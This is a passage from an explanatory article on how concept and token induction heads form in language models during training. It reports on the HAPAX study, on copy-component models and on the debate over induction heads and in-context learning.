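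### Whether the model does this arithmetic

The parallelograms show how information is arranged in the lens's output, but not that Llama-2-7b subtracts Greece from Athens when it answers a question about capitals. Jack Merullo and colleagues found that later feed-forward networks in GPT-2 Medium produce a vector that turns "Poland" into "Warsaw" when added to it. Feucht and colleagues speculate that this may be the same kind of vector as Athens − Greece in the concept lens's output, and that later layers have learned to operate on the concept heads' output.

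The order of the layers fits, since the top concept heads are mostly in the first half or so of the network. But the two results come from different models, and nobody has compared the vectors directly. One way to compare them would be to add the lens's version of Athens − Greece to a later hidden state that represents Poland in Llama-2-7b. If "Warsaw" became the most likely answer, that would at least show that the model can use the difference the lens reveals.

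All the arithmetic results come from Llama-2-7b, the model in which the two routes separate most cleanly. In Pythia-6.9b, where disabling token heads also damages translation, the two lenses might give more similar results. Head rankings already exist for Pythia-6.9b, OLMo-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, so the study could be repeated on those models without a new search for heads.

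## How the two kinds of head form during training

Some developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved at intervals during training. Researchers can run the same tests on each checkpoint to look for signs that concept induction heads develop from token induction heads.

### Concept heads that first copied tokens

Feucht and colleagues computed both copying scores throughout the training of OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b, the only two of their four models with public checkpoints. Some of the top concept heads in OLMo-2-7b had high token copying scores before they became concept heads, so Feucht and colleagues suggest that concept heads might develop from token heads. The pattern is less clear in Pythia-6.9b.

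This is thin evidence. The plot shows only the top four concept heads in each model, chosen by their scores in the finished model, which leaves out any heads that copied tokens early and never became concept heads. If most strong heads go through a phase of copying tokens, we would expect some concept heads to do so too. A better test would start from the heads with high token copying scores at an early checkpoint and check whether they are more likely than other heads in the same layers to end up copying words.

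A head's concept copying score could also rise as earlier layers improved, even if the head's own weights stayed the same. A head can copy a whole word only once earlier layers have learned to combine the word's tokens. Until then, a head that copies the next "thing" has only single tokens to copy.

### Changes of role are common

Heads often change roles during training. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) examined three models with about a billion active parameters at ten checkpoints each. Of the heads that qualified as induction heads when the circuit first formed or at the end of training, only about a third qualified at both points. Some of the early induction heads later attended mostly to the start of the text, and the models no longer needed them for copying. Others later attended to earlier occurrences of the current token, and ablation showed that copying still relied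 on them.

Xu sorted heads by their attention on random tokens, which contain no multi-token words to copy, so the study could not have detected an early induction head turning into a concept head.

Yin and Steinhardt found that many function vector heads, which carry information about the task, began as induction heads. Their induction scores fell as their function vector scores rose, and no head changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction is easier to learn and helps a model develop the more complex function vector mechanism.

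This resembles the pattern in OLMo-2-7b. The two observations may partly concern the same heads, since concept copying scores and function vector scores are weakly correlated. But neither observation shows that a head must copy tokens first. Testing this requires training a model in a setting where copying tokens helps little and seeing what still develops.

### The 2022 hypothesis

The idea that token copying comes first is part of a broader debate about in-context learning, a model's ability to make use of earlier text in its prompt. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in large models. They measured it by how much a model's predictions improve over the course of a text:

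in-context learning score = loss at the 500th token − loss at the 50th token

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, so a better prediction has a lower loss. The score is averaged over many texts, and a more negative score means the additional context improves the model's predictions more.

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training. In every model with more than one layer, the score improved sharply during a short early phase, when induction heads also formed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, places this phase after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens and notes that the shared timing does not establish that the heads caused the improvement.

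Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture so that each position's key included information about the previous token, which meant an induction head no longer depended on an earlier layer. Single-layer models then developed in-context learning that they otherwise lacked, and deeper models developed it sooner. Disabling induction heads in small models greatly reduced in-context learning. The researchers described the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal for small models without feed-forward networks, but only medium and correlational for large models.

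Yin and Steinhardt later showed that the importance of induction heads depends on how in-context learning is measured. Many researchers use the term to mean accuracy on a task after seeing a few examples, rather than a falling loss. In 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, this accuracy depended mainly on function vector heads. In the larger models, induction heads affected the loss-based measure more than function vector heads did, although the gap shrank with size. Olsson and colleagues could therefore be largely right about falling loss but wrong about tasks such as giving antonyms.

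Model size also explains part of the disagreement. In the smallest model Yin and Steinhardt tested, disabling either kind of head had a similar effect on task accuracy, and the earlier studies had focused mostly on small models.

These ablations leave one version of the 2022 hypothesis open. A trained model may no longer need its induction heads for a task, but it might have needed them during training to learn the heads it now uses.

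### Training without a reward for copying

Şahin and colleagues tested this with a training method called HAPAX, named after *hapax legomenon*, a word that occurs only once in a text. The model trains on ordinary text, but the loss excludes tokens that it could predict by copying. They first posted the work in November 2025 as *In-Context Learning Without Copying* and have since revised it.

Suppose the text is "The waxwing saw another waxwing", with these tokens:

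The | w | ax | wing | saw | another | w | ax | wing

HAPAX looks at each token together with the one before it. If the same pair occurred earlier in the text, the second token of the pair does not count:

| Token in the second "waxwing" | Pair | Did the pair occur earlier? | Does the token count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | another, w | No | Yes |
| ax | w, ax | Yes | No |
| wing | ax, wing | Yes | No |

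The loss is then an average over the positions that count:

loss = − average over counted positions t of log P(x(t) | all earlier tokens)

The model can still attend to the second "ax" and "wing", but it does not learn from its predictions of them.

There is independent evidence that these repeated pairs lead to induction heads. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, varied the statistics of the training text. Whether induction heads formed depended strongly on how often pairs of neighboring tokens repeated and how reliably the first token predicted the second.

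The mask penalizes copying as well as withholding the reward for it, because a token counts toward the loss only if it differs from every token that followed the current one earlier in the text. For example, if "w" appeared again and "it" followed, "it" would count, and a model that had confidently predicted "ax" would incur a high loss.

The mask leaves more incentive to copy whole words. In the example, the second "w" counts toward the loss, and a token induction head cannot predict it from "another" because that word has not appeared before. Information that the text is about waxwings could help predict it. HAPAX is a useful test for concept heads because it mainly discourages the verbatim route.

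### How much token copying remained

Şahin and colleagues trained an ordinary model and a HAPAX model, each with a billion parameters and 128 attention heads, on the Pile for 20,000 steps. The HAPAX mask excluded 31.7% of the tokens, so the HAPAX model learned from about 28 billion and the ordinary model from 40 billion.

At step 5,000, the ordinary model continued repeated random sequences correctly 93.7% of the time, compared with 13.3% for the HAPAX model. A control model with a random mask scored 93.5%, so having fewer tokens to learn from does not explain the difference. The HAPAX model still learned to copy to some extent, but at the end of training its accuracy was 66% lower than the ordinary model's.

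Only one of the HAPAX model's 128 heads had a strong prefix matching score, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. Two more training runs gave similar results, with one or two such heads under HAPAX and eight or nine without it. Of the ten HAPAX heads with the highest prefix matching scores, six made the correct token less likely. These six attended to the token that a copying head would promote and then suppressed it, as we might expect if training penalizes copying.

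Previous-token heads, which could be useful for other purposes such as detokenization, may produce some prefix matching as a by-product. To test this, Şahin and colleagues took the output of a layer with a previous-token head from the ordinary model at step 5,000 and inserted it into the same model before any training. The highest prefix matching score rose from 0.076 to 0.122. Every head that scored above 0.10 was among the five strongest in the finished model. The scores are low, but they suggest that a head's random starting weights can predispose it to become an induction head.

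The same technique could help explain the concept heads in OLMo-2-7b. A researcher could insert the early layers' output from a late checkpoint into an early one. If a future concept head immediately began to copy names, the head was already able to copy words and had only lacked whole-word representations.

Şahin and colleagues had tried more direct ways to prevent induction heads, without success. When they penalized the attention pattern itself, the model learned to copy by attending to a neighboring position. When they reset the weights of strong induction heads in a smaller model, it formed about three times as many. Models seem to learn to copy by one mechanism or another as long as training rewards copying.

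### Tasks that require more than copying

Şahin and colleagues then tested the models on 34 tasks whose answers cannot simply be copied from the prompt, such as naming a country's capital or translating a word. Each prompt gave five examples. In the first version of the study, the two models differed significantly on 21 tasks, and the HAPAX model did better on 13 of them. It did much worse on most tasks that require copying. For example, it picked out the first of three words only 19.1% of the time, compared with 94.9% for the ordinary model.

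Even in the 34 tasks, the correct answer sometimes appears among the examples. One task asks which instrument a musician plays and has only four possible answers, so a model can often be right by repeating an earlier one. Şahin and colleagues therefore repeated the tests with examples that never contained the answer. These are the results for a larger pair of models, with 2.8 billion parameters:

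| Type of task | Ordinary model | HAPAX model | Ordinary model, answer excluded | HAPAX model, answer excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and capitalization (8 tasks) | 25.1% | 30.0% | 23.2% | 34.8% |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 36.1% | 41.8% | 36.1% | 41.9% |
| Factual knowledge (11) | 21.4% | 24.9% | 16.5% | 28.3% |
| Translation into English (8) | 9.6% | 13.3% | 9.6% | 13.3% |
| Questions about whole passages (3) | 41.2% | 23.2% | 12.7% | 55.6% |
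| All 34 | 23.0% | 25.2% | 18.4% | 30.3% |

When the correct answer was excluded from the examples, the HAPAX model did better than the ordinary model on all 29 tasks that showed a significant difference. But this comparison probably overstates its advantage. One task is to label a text's sentiment as positive or negative. If the right label is excluded, all five examples show the wrong one, so a model that avoids repetition can succeed by elimination. The HAPAX model scored 86.7% on this task and the ordinary model 20.6%. When the examples could include the right label, the HAPAX model scored 28.8% and the ordinary model 61.9%.

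The rows for word forms and translation are more informative, because excluding the answer hardly affects them. The HAPAX model has a modest lead in both, so a strong ability to copy tokens does not seem necessary for these tasks.

Translation is the closest of these tasks to concept induction, but neither model is good at it. Even from French, their best language, the larger models translated only 19.2% and 25.1% of words correctly. In the smaller pair, the ordinary model translated 11.0% correctly from French and 0.4% from Japanese. The results show that suppressing token copying did not impede the little translation ability that such models develop, but they are weak evidence about how the meaning route develops in a model that translates well.

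Şahin and colleagues also trained a stricter version that masked near-matches, such as "National" with and without a space before it. The masking excluded 52.5% of tokens and lowered copying accuracy by 89% relative to the ordinary model. The stricter model did worse on most other tasks, perhaps partly because it had much less to learn from, but it was more accurate than the ordinary model at translating from each of the eight languages.

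### What the early jump measured

HAPAX also helps explain the sudden improvement that Olsson and colleagues saw. In one of the additional runs, the ordinary model's benefit from context, measured by loss, peaked at step 1,600, after about 3 billion tokens. The HAPAX model showed no such jump, and its score later became worse than zero. Yet the two models learned the 34 tasks at about the same time. With answers excluded, both stayed below 3% until step 3,000 and then improved.

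Şahin and colleagues then recalculated the measure using only tokens that copying could not predict. On these tokens, both models improved gradually, and the HAPAX model benefited slightly more from context. The early jump therefore seems to come mostly from learning to copy exact text, which is useful for nearly a third of tokens in the training data.

This is good evidence against the broad version of the 2022 hypothesis, which holds that the same heads provide most in-context learning of every kind. A weaker version is still possible, because the HAPAX model kept one strong prefix-matching head and some copying ability. A small amount of induction might be enough to help other mechanisms develop.

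### Whether concept heads need token heads

To see whether concept heads had formed, Şahin and colleagues computed the concept copying score for every head in both models. The two models' scores look alike when ranked from highest to lowest. The score depends on the second token of a name, so the HAPAX model developed heads that promote this token even though HAPAX excludes it whenever a name is repeated in the training text.

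The revised study's limitations section describes concept heads as causally important, but its appendix reports only their scores. The appendix includes a test of how disabling function vector heads affects tasks like the 34 above, but no such test for the top concept heads. The scores come from names in artificial prompts, so they do not show that the HAPAX model uses these heads to translate.

Ablating the top concept heads in the HAPAX model would test this. Ideally, the test would measure the probability of the correct word rather than accuracy, because the model translates so few words correctly.

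Similar rankings also don't show that the heads developed in the same way. Şahin and colleagues saved checkpoints every 100 steps, so it should be possible to compute both copying scores throughout training. If the heads that become concept heads in the HAPAX model never went through a phase of strong token copying, that would be direct evidence that concept heads don't need such a phase.

The existing results can be reconciled with those from OLMo-2-7b if concept heads often start by copying tokens when training rewards it, but don't need to. But OLMo-2-7b is about seven times as large as the smaller HAPAX model and was trained on about 100 times as much text, so the two models may also just develop differently.

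### A built-in copying component

HAPAX removes the reward for copying. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, kept the reward and gave the model another way to earn it. They added a component after the last layer that compares the current hidden state with those at earlier positions and assigns each position a weight. Adding the weights of all positions that hold the same token gives that token's probability of being copied. The model mixes this with its ordinary prediction:

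P(token) = (1 − λ) × P_ordinary(token) + λ × P_copy(token)

The model sets λ, a number between 0 and 1, separately at each position, and learns from the usual loss when to copy. If nothing in the text is worth copying, λ can fall close to zero.

Godey and Artzi then counted induction heads, defined as heads with a prefix matching score above 0.3, in models with 1.7 billion parameters. On repeated random sequences totaling 128 tokens, the models with the copying component had 4 induction heads, and the ordinary models had 13 to 15. The models that combined the copying component with ordinary attention over the whole text, in some or all layers, also copied almost perfectly at every length tested. At 2,048 tokens, an ordinary model's predictions for the repeated half were worse than random guessing.

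This fits the explanation that induction heads form because copying lowers the loss. About 60% of the tokens in the training text had already appeared within the same 4,000-token stretch, so copying could lower the loss a lot. When another component could do much of the copying, the model developed fewer heads for it.

The models with the component also scored 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points higher on average on standard benchmarks. Godey and Artzi attribute the gains mainly to the extra path by which the training signal reaches earlier layers. When they blocked this path and left the component in place, most of the benefit disappeared, so the gains don't show that having fewer induction heads made the models better.

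Godey and Artzi did not measure concept copying, but their models would be useful for studying it. The new component can copy only tokens already in the text, so it cannot turn "saumons" into "salmon". If concept heads form independently of token heads, the models with the component should have about as many concept heads as the ordinary models. If concept heads usually develop from token heads, the models with the component may have fewer. Godey and Artzi have released their models, so other researchers could check by ranking each model's heads by concept copying score.
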